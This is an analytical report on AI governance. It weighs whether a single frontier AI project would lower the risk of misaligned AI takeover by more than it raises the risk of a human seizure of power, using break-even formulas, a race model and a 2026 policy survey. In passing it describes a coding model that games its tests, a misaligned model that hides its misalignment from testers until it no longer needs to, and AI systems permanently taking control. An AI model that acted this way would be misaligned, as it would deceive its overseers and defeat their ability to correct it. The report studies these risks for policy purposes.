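# When would a single national or international frontier AI project do more good than harm? Break-even probabilities for misalignment and concentration of power

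## What is a single frontier AI project, and what would it replace?

Under a single frontier AI project, only one organisation, national or international, may develop the most capable artificial intelligence in its territory or coalition. No government had announced such a project by December 2026. A handful of American companies were building leading systems in competition with one another and with Chinese developers, and a single American project would replace those companies with one organisation. Supporters usually argue that competition pushes developers to hurry and neglect safety, while opponents usually argue that whoever controlled the one remaining developer could gain much wider power.

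*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI, but its exact definition matters less to the choice between one project and several than whether AI becomes able to run a research programme, a military operation or a ministry with few humans involved. *Superintelligence* usually means AI far beyond the best human experts. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, so the phrase in an official American title may mean no more than "AI".

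Developers train an AI system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, rather than by writing out its goals, so the system may end up pursuing something nobody intended. This is called *misalignment*. A mild case is a coding model that learns to pass the tests without fixing the program. The extreme case is an *AI takeover*, in which misaligned AI systems permanently take control from humans, whether or not anyone dies.

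In a *seizure of power*, a person or small group uses AI to take lasting, unaccountable control of a leading state or of the world. Better alignment would not help, because the AI may already work exactly as its owners want. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers and clerks, who can refuse. AI that does those jobs would remove that obstacle.

### The forms it could take

In the simplest version, the government owns the laboratories, employs the researchers and sets the goal, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project. A government could instead contract with one company, let it keep its staff and shareholders, and bar all others from developing frontier AI.

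Several governments could also pool money and computing power in a coalition and share control of it, roughly as European states do at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the research organisation Forethought tentatively recommends a US-led coalition modelled on Intelsat, which set up the first global communications satellite network. Every state could join a UN-led body, including those that a narrower coalition would be racing against, but it would need the consent of governments that agree on very little.

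These arrangements differ a lot in who controls them, but each is a single project only if it is exclusive. A government laboratory that competed with OpenAI would just be one more competitor. Forethought observes that proposals for an international project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it, though one note in the series argues for a narrower monopoly covering only the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI's ability to do AI research. The exclusivity would always be limited to participants, so an American project would leave Chinese developers where they are, and a coalition would leave out anyone who had not joined.

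### Regulation and public ownership

Heavy regulation is a different policy from a single project. A government can license developers, impose safety tests and block the release of a dangerous model while leaving five companies in business, though all five may move more slowly.

Public ownership also doesn't determine how many developers there are, and the political debate of 2026 is confusing on this point because people use "nationalization" to mean several things. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), separates "hard" nationalization, meaning government ownership, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He counts Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own 50 percent of the large AI companies as soft. President Trump has also talked about federal stakes, and OpenAI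 was reportedly discussing a stake of 5 percent, according to Masnick (2026), in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies*. If the state owned half of every large developer, there would still be several developers unless it used its votes to merge them. A state contract with one company could produce a single project without the state owning a share.

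Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the hard kind of nationalization. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), a column that the news site Zeteo published on 30 October, he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy oligarchs. He attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports because, on his reading, it would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. He also cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Ackerman does not claim to know whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to inflate share prices, but he thinks either would count against the companies' owners.

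Some readers took the column for a bailout plan. Ackerman replied three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Confiscation would settle who owns the companies, but the government would still have to decide whether to merge them or let them keep competing. The safety argument for a single project requires the competition to end. Ackerman also thinks that a few private owners already hold dangerous power, and anyone who agrees should put the risk of a seizure of power well above zero even with several projects.

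Thierer, writing in June, rejects every version. He argues that markets are a process of discovery, in which firms try competing ideas and learn from the results which ones work. Officials who co-owned AI systems would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop, and he expects this to harm innovation, national competitiveness and free speech. He would address concerns about AI through broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulation. His argument is strongest against a true single project, where one organisation's technical bets replace everyone's, and much weaker against a small stake without voting rights. Thierer treats both as resting on the dangerous premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets, but someone could easily accept a small stake and oppose a single project.

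### Two baselines

Whether one project would do more good than harm depends on what it would replace. The baseline could be competing companies under today's light regulation, or competing companies under strong regulation, with binding safety tests, security standards and an authority that can delay a release. "Several projects" can mean either, and an argument for preferring a single project to today's companies may not hold if those companies were well regulated.

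Suppose a company cuts a safety test from three months to three weeks because a competitor is about to release a similar model. Merging the two companies into a single project would remove the competitor, and so the reason for the shortcut. But a rule requiring both companies to run the full three-month test would also prevent the shortcut while keeping the companies separate. If the companies would otherwise be lightly regulated, the whole improvement is a benefit of the merger. If the rule would have been in force anyway, the merger's only benefit is to remove any rushing the rule didn't prevent.

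This is close to the reasoning in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Forethought calls the overall answer very unclear, but its tentative best guess is that centralization is probably net bad because it would concentrate power. That guess rests partly on the claims that regulating the bad effects of racing between western projects seems "pretty feasible" and that companies also compete to look safe. Someone who expects no such regulation has to drop that part of the argument, and could view a single project more favorably while sharing all of Forethought's worries about dictatorship.

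A fair comparison also has to make similar assumptions about the government's competence on both sides. A government that cannot pass or enforce a safety law for five companies may not be much better at supervising one enormous project, particularly one that it depends on. Comparing the companies as they actually behave with a single project as its designers would like it to behave therefore unfairly favors the project.

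The baseline also matters for the risk of a seizure of power. Forethought points out that if power would concentrate heavily even with several projects, say because one company pulled far ahead, merging them adds less danger than it would if the competitors were evenly matched.

### The position at the end of 2026

The actual situation is much nearer to the lightly regulated baseline. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The first five develop frontier models in competition with one another; Nvidia is best known for the chips that AI developers use. Under the accord each company promises to

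- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not break into computer systems in unintended ways;
- empower an internal team to check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing;
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing the controls and seeing that the company fixes any problems.

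The accord is voluntary and created no new law. Business Standard notes that it also has no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The signers do allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

Administration officials met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have the board committees meet by the same day. An older scheme, under which the government reviews frontier models before release, is also voluntary. Trump set it up by an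 order of 2 June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). If the companies keep their promises, late 2026 may turn out to be an early stage in the move toward the well-regulated baseline, but no regulator can currently compel them to keep the accord.

The American "Super Intelligence Force" is a coordinating office, though its name could suggest a single frontier AI project. Trump announced it on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The Force is meant to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps its lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. Clayton must also plan responses to threats that AI makes possible, according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. These duties do not include building a frontier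 model or merging the companies that do.

The Genesis Mission comes closer in style, and people compared it to the Manhattan Project when an executive order created it in late 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to build a computing platform that speeds up scientific discovery. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and industry partners $2.5 billion in computing power, access to their models and other help. About 70 organisations had joined the mission's consortium. Its director, Darío Gil, said that funding was limiting its impact, and both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for a separate $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office. Since the mission uses private companies' models, it depends on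 the competing developers that a single project would replace.

In one respect, American policy works against a single project. MyChesCo's *Trump Orders Faster AI Deployment Across U.S. Military, Intelligence Agencies* reports that a security memorandum of June 2026 requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to obtain advanced models from several vendors, so that they rely less on any one of them. Other governments do not appear to be taking over AI companies either, though one could be running a secret programme. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, S. Yash Kalash of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, surveys the United States, India, Europe, Britain, the Gulf states and China, and finds that governments are gaining influence through equity stakes, subsidies and procurement rather than takeovers.

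The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both called for a regulatory framework in September 2026 but did not mention nationalization, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). Altman had gone further in the spring, saying he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he added that this did not seem very likely on the current path. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes his remarks.

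A single project could lower the chance that developers in a hurry build AI that takes control away from humans. It could also raise the chance that a few people use the only frontier AI in their country or coalition to rule everyone else.

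## At what probabilities does one project become the better choice?

A single project is worth having if it would reduce the expected harm from AI takeover by more than it would increase the expected harm from seizures of power. The answer depends more on how much the project would change the probability of each disaster than on how likely each one is now. Someone who puts AI takeover at 30 percent and a seizure of power at 5 percent should still oppose a single project if it would barely reduce the first probability and would triple the second.

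A search of the web and preprints found no published calculation of the break-even probabilities, so this report derives its own. The closest work is Forethought's 2024 note on a single western project. Forethought doubted that AI takeover was likely and bad enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power, but admitted that it had not "modeled it out". It also put the risk from misalignment below 10 percent and acknowledged that many other people's estimates were higher.

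### The inequality

We measure losses against a future in which humans keep control of AI and no small group rules everyone else. The loss from AI takeover is 1, and the loss from a seizure of power is r, its *relative badness*. If r is 1, the two outcomes are equally bad. If r is 0.2, a 5 percent chance of a seizure of power is as bad as a 1 percent chance of AI takeover. People disagree widely about r. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* gives reasons why it could exceed 1, while a forum post, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, puts the risk of very bad outcomes at only 1 to 10 percent.

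With several projects, let a be the probability of AI takeover and h the probability of a seizure of power. The expected loss is each probability multiplied by the loss it brings:

a + h × r

A single project changes both probabilities. Let f be the fraction of a that it removes, so that the chance of AI takeover falls to (1 − f) × a. Let k be the *concentration multiplier*, the number by which it multiplies h. If merging the developers would double the chance of a seizure of power, k is 2. The merger may have other effects too, and m is their net cost in the same units. The expected loss under a single project is therefore

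(1 − f) × a + k × h × r + m

One project is better when this total is lower than the total for several projects. Subtracting the terms that appear on both sides leaves

f × a > (k − 1) × h × r + m

On the left is the takeover risk that the merger removes. On the right is the seizure risk that it adds, weighted by how bad a seizure of power would be, plus any other cost. If m is zero, dividing both sides by f and h gives

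a / h > (k − 1) × r / f

The right-hand side is the *break-even ratio*. One project is the better choice if the ratio of the probability of AI takeover to the probability of a seizure of power exceeds it. When m is zero, only the ratio of the two risks matters, so someone who puts them at 20 and 10 percent should reach the same decision as someone who puts them at 2 and 1 percent, provided they agree about k, r and f. When m is above zero, the size of the risks matters too, because a fixed harm equal to 1 percentage point of takeover risk is small compared with a 20 percent chance of AI takeover but large compared with a 2 percent chance.

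The usual safety argument for a merger is about racing, so it helps to split f in two. Let s be the share of a that exists because developers hurry to beat each other, and w the fraction of this race-driven risk that the merger removes. Then f = s × w, and the condition becomes

s × a / h > (k − 1) × r / w

In this form, the total risk of AI takeover, a, matters only through s × a, the part that comes from racing. A researcher who thinks alignment is so hard that even patient developers would usually fail might put a at 50 percent but s, the share due to racing, at only 0.1, which gives 5 percentage points of race-driven risk. A more hopeful colleague who puts a at 10 percent and s at 0.6 gets 6 points, and so has slightly more reason to want the race to end, if the two agree about everything else in the formula.

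### More projects, more chances to fail

Splitting f this way leaves out one argument for merging that doesn't depend on racing. A reader commenting on Forethought's note compared each attempt to build AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are misaligned AIs. More projects mean more draws, even if nobody hurries. If each of five unhurried projects had an independent 5 percent chance of producing an AI that takes over, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 percent. A single project with the same 5 percent risk would reduce that chance by 78 percent, even if s were zero.

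One defender of the note replied that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, and was more worried about a misaligned AI with no powerful aligned systems around it. Another argued that one responsible laboratory might save the rest, for example by sharing a working alignment method or by showing in experiments that standard training produces power-seeking AI. The reader who had proposed the urn doubted that companies would give competitors valuable methods, and thought that attack was easier than defence, so one bad draw could be fatal even after a good one.

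The five failures in the example would probably not be independent either. If all the laboratories train their models in much the same way, a flawed method is likely to fail for all of them or for none, so the extra draws add little risk. Anyone who finds the urn argument persuasive would need to use a larger f directly in the first inequality, because s × w would understate it.

### An illustrative example

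The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a and h are both 10 percent, and racing accounts for 60 percent of the takeover risk (s = 0.6). Suppose a single project would remove half of that portion (w = 0.5), so f is 0.3, but would also make a seizure of power 1.5 times as likely (k = 1.5).

In this example, merging into one project lowers the chance of AI takeover from 10 to 7 percent and raises the chance of a seizure of power from 10 to 15 percent. If a seizure of power would be r times as bad as AI takeover, the 3-point reduction and the 5-point increase balance when r is 0.6. One project is therefore the better choice only if a seizure of power would be less than 60 percent as bad as AI takeover. If the two were equally bad (r = 1), AI takeover would have to be at least 1.67 times as likely as a seizure of power before the merger to justify it, but in the example they are equally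 likely.

Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the example | Takeover risk removed (points) | Seizure risk added (points) | Break-even r | Break-even a/h if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| a rises to 20% | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| h falls to 5% | 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| s falls to 0.3 | 1.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 3.33 |
| w rises to 0.8 | 4.8 | 5 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
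| k falls to 1.2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| k rises to 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.15 | 6.67 |

The result is most sensitive to k. The harm from a merger is proportional to k − 1, so it is two and a half times as large with a multiplier of 1.5 as with 1.2. When both risks start low, the chance of a seizure of power also has much more room to rise than the takeover risk has to fall. A merger cannot remove more takeover risk than there is, so with a at 10 percent the gain can never exceed 10 points. Forethought's estimate of less than 10 percent for misalignment therefore provides much of the support for its conclusion, independent of any argument about racing.

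The choice of baseline enters through a and s. In the example, 6 of the 10 points of takeover risk come from racing. Suppose that strong regulation of several companies would already remove 3 of those 6. The merger would then remove half of the remaining 3, a gain of 1.5 points in place of 3, and break-even r would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. (This assumes that regulation leaves h alone.)

### The other costs and benefits

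There are serious reasons m could be positive or negative. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that catastrophic misuse of bioweapons would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, and that great-power war would cease to be a risk if all power ended up in one country. These benefits would make m smaller or negative. But getting there could be dangerous, which would make m larger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises the assumption that the United States could reach superintelligence without China launching a preventive war to stop it.

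A small change in the chance of a war could change break-even r a lot. If a merger added 5 points to the chance of a war half as bad as AI takeover, m would be 2.5 points. That would leave only 0.5 points of the example's gain to set against the added seizure risk, and break-even r would drop to 0.1.

Theft of the models is harder to place. In a made-up example from one commenter on Forethought's note, a thief has a 50 percent chance of breaking into one central project but a 33 percent chance against each of three separate companies, because the effort is spread over three targets. The thief would still get into at least one of the three about 70 percent of the time. Forethought argues, however, that a single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, so its better security might not help. In either case, a theft that ends in AI takeover belongs in a, and a theft that lets somebody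 seize power belongs in h, so including it in m would count it twice.

### When no ratio will do

Dividing by f is only safe when f is positive. If a merger made racing worse overall, f would be negative, and the break-even ratio would no longer mean what it did above. With m at zero there are four cases:

| | Seizure of power becomes more likely (k above 1) | Seizure of power becomes less likely (k below 1) |
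|---|---|---|
| **AI takeover becomes less likely (f positive)** | One project is better if a/h is above the break-even ratio | One project is always better |
| **AI takeover becomes more likely (f negative)** | Several projects are always better | One project is better if a/h is below the break-even ratio |

A threshold exists only when the merger makes one danger smaller and the other larger. If it makes both larger, someone who believes AI takeover is very likely has more reason to oppose the merger, because it increases a danger that is already large.

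A negative f is possible. A single American project would end the race between American companies, but China might respond by speeding up, and the harm from a more intense race between the two countries could outweigh the benefit of ending the domestic one. Forethought thinks such a response is likely. 80,000 Hours accepts that a sole developer would have less reason to skimp on safety, but warns that the struggle to become the sole developer could raise the stakes and encourage riskier bets. It concludes that the net effect on other AI risks "isn't clear".

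It is harder to see how one project could make a seizure of power less likely, but Forethought describes one way in a footnote. Competing American companies might pull so far ahead of China that the United States could dominate the world. If merging them slowed them down enough for China to keep up, power would be spread more evenly. Forethought lists the conditions this would require and gives the scenario little weight. The smaller American lead would also give both countries more reason to hurry. The scenario may therefore belong in the bottom right of the table, where one project is attractive mainly to people who fear dictators much more than they fear misaligned AI.

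k could also be below 1 because a single project leaves fewer groups in a position to seize power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which describes a US-led allied partnership, acknowledges that the partnership would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". If the only danger came from the people running those four projects, and each group had a 2.5 percent chance of seizing power, the total risk would be close to 10 percent. A single project would raise that risk only if its leaders were more than four times as likely to succeed as any one of the four groups. A drop from four projects to one doesn't therefore imply a multiplier of 4, though the leaders of a single project might well be more than four times as likely to succeed, since they would have more resources and no rival able to expose them.

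The average value of f can differ from zero even when its sign is uncertain. If someone gives a 60 percent chance that a merger would remove half of the takeover risk and a 40 percent chance that it would increase the risk by a fifth, the average f is 0.22. With a at 10 percent, the expected gain is 2.2 percentage points, which can go into the inequality as usual. f has to be averaged before dividing by it, because a ratio with f in the denominator can become extremely large, positive or negative, when f might be close to zero. It is also safer to calculate f × a for each scenario and then average the results, because a merger that worked best in the scenarios where racing was most dangerous would be worth more than the separate averages of f and a suggest.

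### Only one of the two disasters can be permanent

We have so far treated h as a separate probability, but if misaligned AI has taken permanent control, no human ruler can have it as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that a catastrophe of deliberate misuse seems to depend on AGI being sufficiently aligned. Operators who cannot make the system pursue their goals cannot use it to set up a dictatorship. A reader of Forethought's note similarly objected that concentrated power is a worry only in futures where humans hold the power.

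It therefore makes sense to define h′ as the chance of a seizure of power given that AI takeover does not happen. Give a good future the value 1, AI takeover the value 0 and a seizure of power the value 1 − r. Leaving out other costs, the expected value of the future is

(1 − a) × (1 − r × h′)

If r is 1, this is the chance of avoiding both disasters. With a and h′ at 10 percent, it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A merger that lowers a to 7 percent and raises h′ to 15 percent gives 0.93 × 0.85, or about 0.79, so having several projects is still slightly better, as in the simpler version.

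When a is high, a merger can be worthwhile even if it raises h′ considerably. Suppose a is 70 percent and the merger reduces it by the same 30 percent, to 49 percent. The chance of avoiding AI takeover then rises from 30 to 51 percent. With several projects and h′ at 10 percent, the value is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. With one project, the value is 0.51 × (1 − h′), which is higher than 0.27 as long as h′ is below about 47 percent. The merger could therefore make a seizure of power more than four times as likely, among the futures that escape AI takeover, and still be worth it.

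The next table repeats the calculation for other starting points, always with f = 0.3, r = 1 and h′ at 10 percent before the merger.

| a with several projects | a with one project | Highest h′ at which one project is still better |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 12.9% |
| 30% | 21% | 20.3% |
| 50% | 35% | 30.8% |
| 70% | 49% | 47.1% |
| 90% | 63% | 75.7% |

A person who expects AI takeover can tolerate a larger increase in h′ than a person who thinks alignment will probably go well, because the first sees fewer good futures for a dictator to spoil. The comparison between the pessimistic researcher and the hopeful colleague also changes if they agree about h′ instead of h. The pessimist is then closer to supporting a merger, despite seeing slightly less risk from racing.

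However, preventing AI takeover also leaves more futures in which a person could seize power. If a is 70 percent and h′ is 10 percent, AI takes over in 700 of 1,000 possible futures. Humans keep control in the other 300, and somebody seizes power in 30 of those. If a merger cuts the AI takeovers to 490, humans keep control in 510 futures, and somebody seizes power in 51 of them even if h′ stays at 10 percent. This increase happens without the merger making any would-be dictator more capable.

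The general condition contains this effect. Writing k′ for the number by which a merger multiplies h′, one project is better when

f × a × (1 − r × k′ × h′) > (1 − a) × (k′ − 1) × h′ × r

The bracket on the left discounts each averted takeover, because the future it rescues may still end in a seizure of power. The factor (1 − a) on the right counts the added danger only in futures where humans would have kept control anyway. These corrections hardly matter when both risks are small. In the original example, they move break-even r from 0.6 to 0.61. But they matter a great deal when a is 70 percent. A k′ of 1.5 then corresponds to an overall k of 2.55, because humans keep control in many more futures under a single project. The simpler inequality still works if k is set to 2.55 and h to 3 percent.

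The discount can even make averting an AI takeover a loss. Forethought remarked in a reply to readers that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction. Suppose r is 2 and, under a single project, 60 percent of the futures without AI takeover would end in a seizure of power. The average value of a future without AI takeover is then 1 − 2 × 0.6, or −0.2, which is lower than the value of AI takeover. Few people hold both beliefs, but for anyone who does, a lower chance of AI takeover is a reason against the merger.

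Even the conditional version assumes that h′ changes only with the number of projects, but h′ may also depend on how reliable alignment is. 80,000 Hours notes that people hoping to seize power may hesitate to use an AI that could turn on them, and more reliable alignment would make them hesitate less. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. If a project used its extra time to solve alignment, its success could raise h′ no matter who was in charge, so k′ has to include that increase as well as the effects of centralization.

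A high value of a doesn't justify a merger that makes racing worse. If a rose from 70 to 77 percent, the chance of humans keeping control would fall from 30 to 23 percent. That would remove nearly a quarter of the good futures, even before accounting for h′. Forethought gave a similar reply to the objection that its case rested on a low estimate of AI takeover. It said that even people with much higher estimates should be unsure about centralizing, because the race with China might get worse.

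### Thresholds for other decisions

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates a related break-even point, the highest risk of immediate extinction from misaligned AI that a society should accept in return for faster growth. With a discount rate of 3 percent, growth that accelerates to 30 percent, and a risk-aversion parameter of 1.5, that risk is about 0.0028 percent. With lower risk aversion, it is much higher. This calculation compares building transformative AI with not building it, whereas the choice between one project and several assumes that somebody builds it either way. A tiny tolerable risk in the growth model therefore does not imply a tiny break-even ratio between one project and several. A weakness of both calculations is that they depend heavily on a value judgement that no experiment can supply.

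*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates when a self-interested state should pause. In its model of two rival states, each does better by stopping when catastrophic risk exceeds its own threshold, which depends on the gap between their capabilities. This can hold even for a leader that would probably win. The model uses 15 percent as its estimate of catastrophic risk. The inequality for a single project leaves out the option of stopping. If a is very high, one project may be better than several, but a pause may be better than either.

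Other models deal with r by assumption. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes that states consider decisive defeat by a rival exactly as bad as disempowerment by misaligned AI, which resembles setting r to 1. It calls this assumption unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) leaves out of its payoffs the possibility that human extinction is much worse than a rival gaining a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Both works are about rule by a foreign power, and a seizure of power at home could be better or worse than that.

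Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes much of the inequality in words. It says that, compared with regulated private companies, an international project could reduce racing, leave more time to deal with misalignment and improve security, but could also lead to abuse of power and less innovation. A coalition with real checks on its leading member might have a lower k than a purely American project. That would reconcile Forethought's tentative support for the coalition with its tentative opposition to a single western project, but neither document gives the numbers needed to check this.

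*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is the most direct formal treatment of the racing side. They model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the chance that any AGI they build is catastrophic. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, which supports a positive f, although their summary of the trade-off does not include the risk of a seizure of power. Regulating resources, giving firms ways to commit to caution, and adding a cautious public developer can also improve welfare, and all of these could leave more than one project in place.

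## How much misalignment risk would ending competition between companies remove?

Nobody has measured how much of the risk of AI takeover comes from companies hurrying to beat one another. The evidence is mainly a theoretical model of an AI race, a few people's guesses about how much extra time would help, and the companies' behaviour in 2026. It suggests that s, the share of the risk due to racing, could well be a third or more. Evidence that merging the companies would remove most of that share is much weaker.

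### What developers lose by hurrying

Testing takes time, and a developer that finds a serious fault may also have to retrain its model while a competitor releases one. Forethought argues that racing makes it harder to invest in safety generally, and harder to slow down or pause between human-level AI and superintelligence, when it expects safety work to be particularly valuable. Researchers could then study systems close to the dangerous ones, with help from capable AI. But a company would also lose the most ground by pausing at that stage, because if AI is doing most of the research, a competitor that keeps going may make as much progress in a month as once took a year.

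One participant in an online debate about pausing AI put the risk of AI takeover at about 30 percent and thought a well-timed two-year pause would cut it by a half or perhaps a third, which is 10 to 15 percentage points. Without a pause, the participant thought, AI might go from matching human researchers to far exceeding them in less than a year, possibly in under four months, with only 3 to 20 percent of the effort going to safety. A pause could give researchers two years instead of a few months, roughly ten times as long, and raise safety's share of the effort from about 7 percent to about 70 percent.

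The other side of that debate put the risk at 4 percent and doubted that even a one-year pause would reduce it much, because safety research depends on feedback from AI in actual use. The reply was that a very fast transition would leave little time for feedback anyway, and that companies could keep deploying existing AI during the pause. The sceptic has a stronger case if the transition would take several years by default.

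Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a few months would be far too short. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he points out that a misaligned model that understands its situation might hide its misalignment until hiding no longer matters, so developers can't count on testing to reveal every fault. They may also have to stop and redo training runs several times on the way to superintelligence, and some safety measures may slow training. He expects solving the problem to take more than a year, and thinks humans without AI help probably couldn't solve it in ten years.

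### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between speed and safety as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level q between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability q and causes a disaster with probability 1 − q. The losers never build an AI, so the probability of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

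μ measures how much a team's capability matters compared with its recklessness. If μ is 1, the least capable team possible could catch up with the most capable team by dropping all its precautions while the most capable team kept all of its own. If μ is 4, doing so would close only a quarter of the gap.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

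Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All the teams then choose the same q, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its q by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a competitor is worth q × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × q × e / μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has made a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

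q = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take big risks and strong ones can be careful. If every team knows every capability, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. This is the highest safety level at which the second team would not gain by taking more risk than the leader.

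The table gives the chance of disaster in several cases, worked out from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| Enmity (e) | μ | Teams | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
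| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but the last two rows contain an exception. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, five teams are slightly safer than two. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks then, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8, when the chance of disaster is already only about 5 percent. The exception is therefore a poor argument against a single project. A lone team gains nothing by cutting precautions because it has nobody to beat, so it chooses complete safety in every row.

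For the same reason, we can't use the model to estimate s. In the model, a team that takes every precaution always succeeds, so all of the risk comes from racing and a merger removes all of it. This means s and w in the break-even formula are both 1 by assumption. The pessimistic researcher who put s at 0.1 could accept all of the mathematics and still reject that assumption.

The model is more useful for thinking about what makes a race worse. People at one American company presumably think a competitor's success would be much better than AI takeover, so the enmity between companies may be low. With e at 0.1, μ at 1 and all capabilities known, the chance of disaster among five teams is about 22 percent, compared with 83 percent when e is 1. It is still that high because a leader with a tiny lead will cut corners even if it wouldn't much mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest several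 ways to reduce enmity, including building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging into a joint project.

Their most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous, and that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now sell their models and publish test scores, so the real situation is much closer to the case where everybody knows who is ahead.

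### Slowing down without merging

Some proposals would slow AI development without ending competition between companies. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit where Kokotajlo works, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making the laboratories more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models, but in monitored data centres and below a shared limit on capabilities. The United States and China would raise the limit together.

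Kokotajlo thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control under current racing conditions, and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. If the chance of losing control were 50 percent and both estimates referred to the same disaster, Plan A would remove about 70 percent of the risk. That would suggest a high s, at least if s covers racing between states as well as between companies.

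This reduction would come from a deal with China, about ten extra years, the publication of training methods, and AI systems from different companies monitoring one another. None of it would come from having a single project, because Plan A keeps many developers, and the monitoring would be harder with only one. Kokotajlo also says Plan A does not need a global regulator, since each country would regulate its own companies while the other countries checked.

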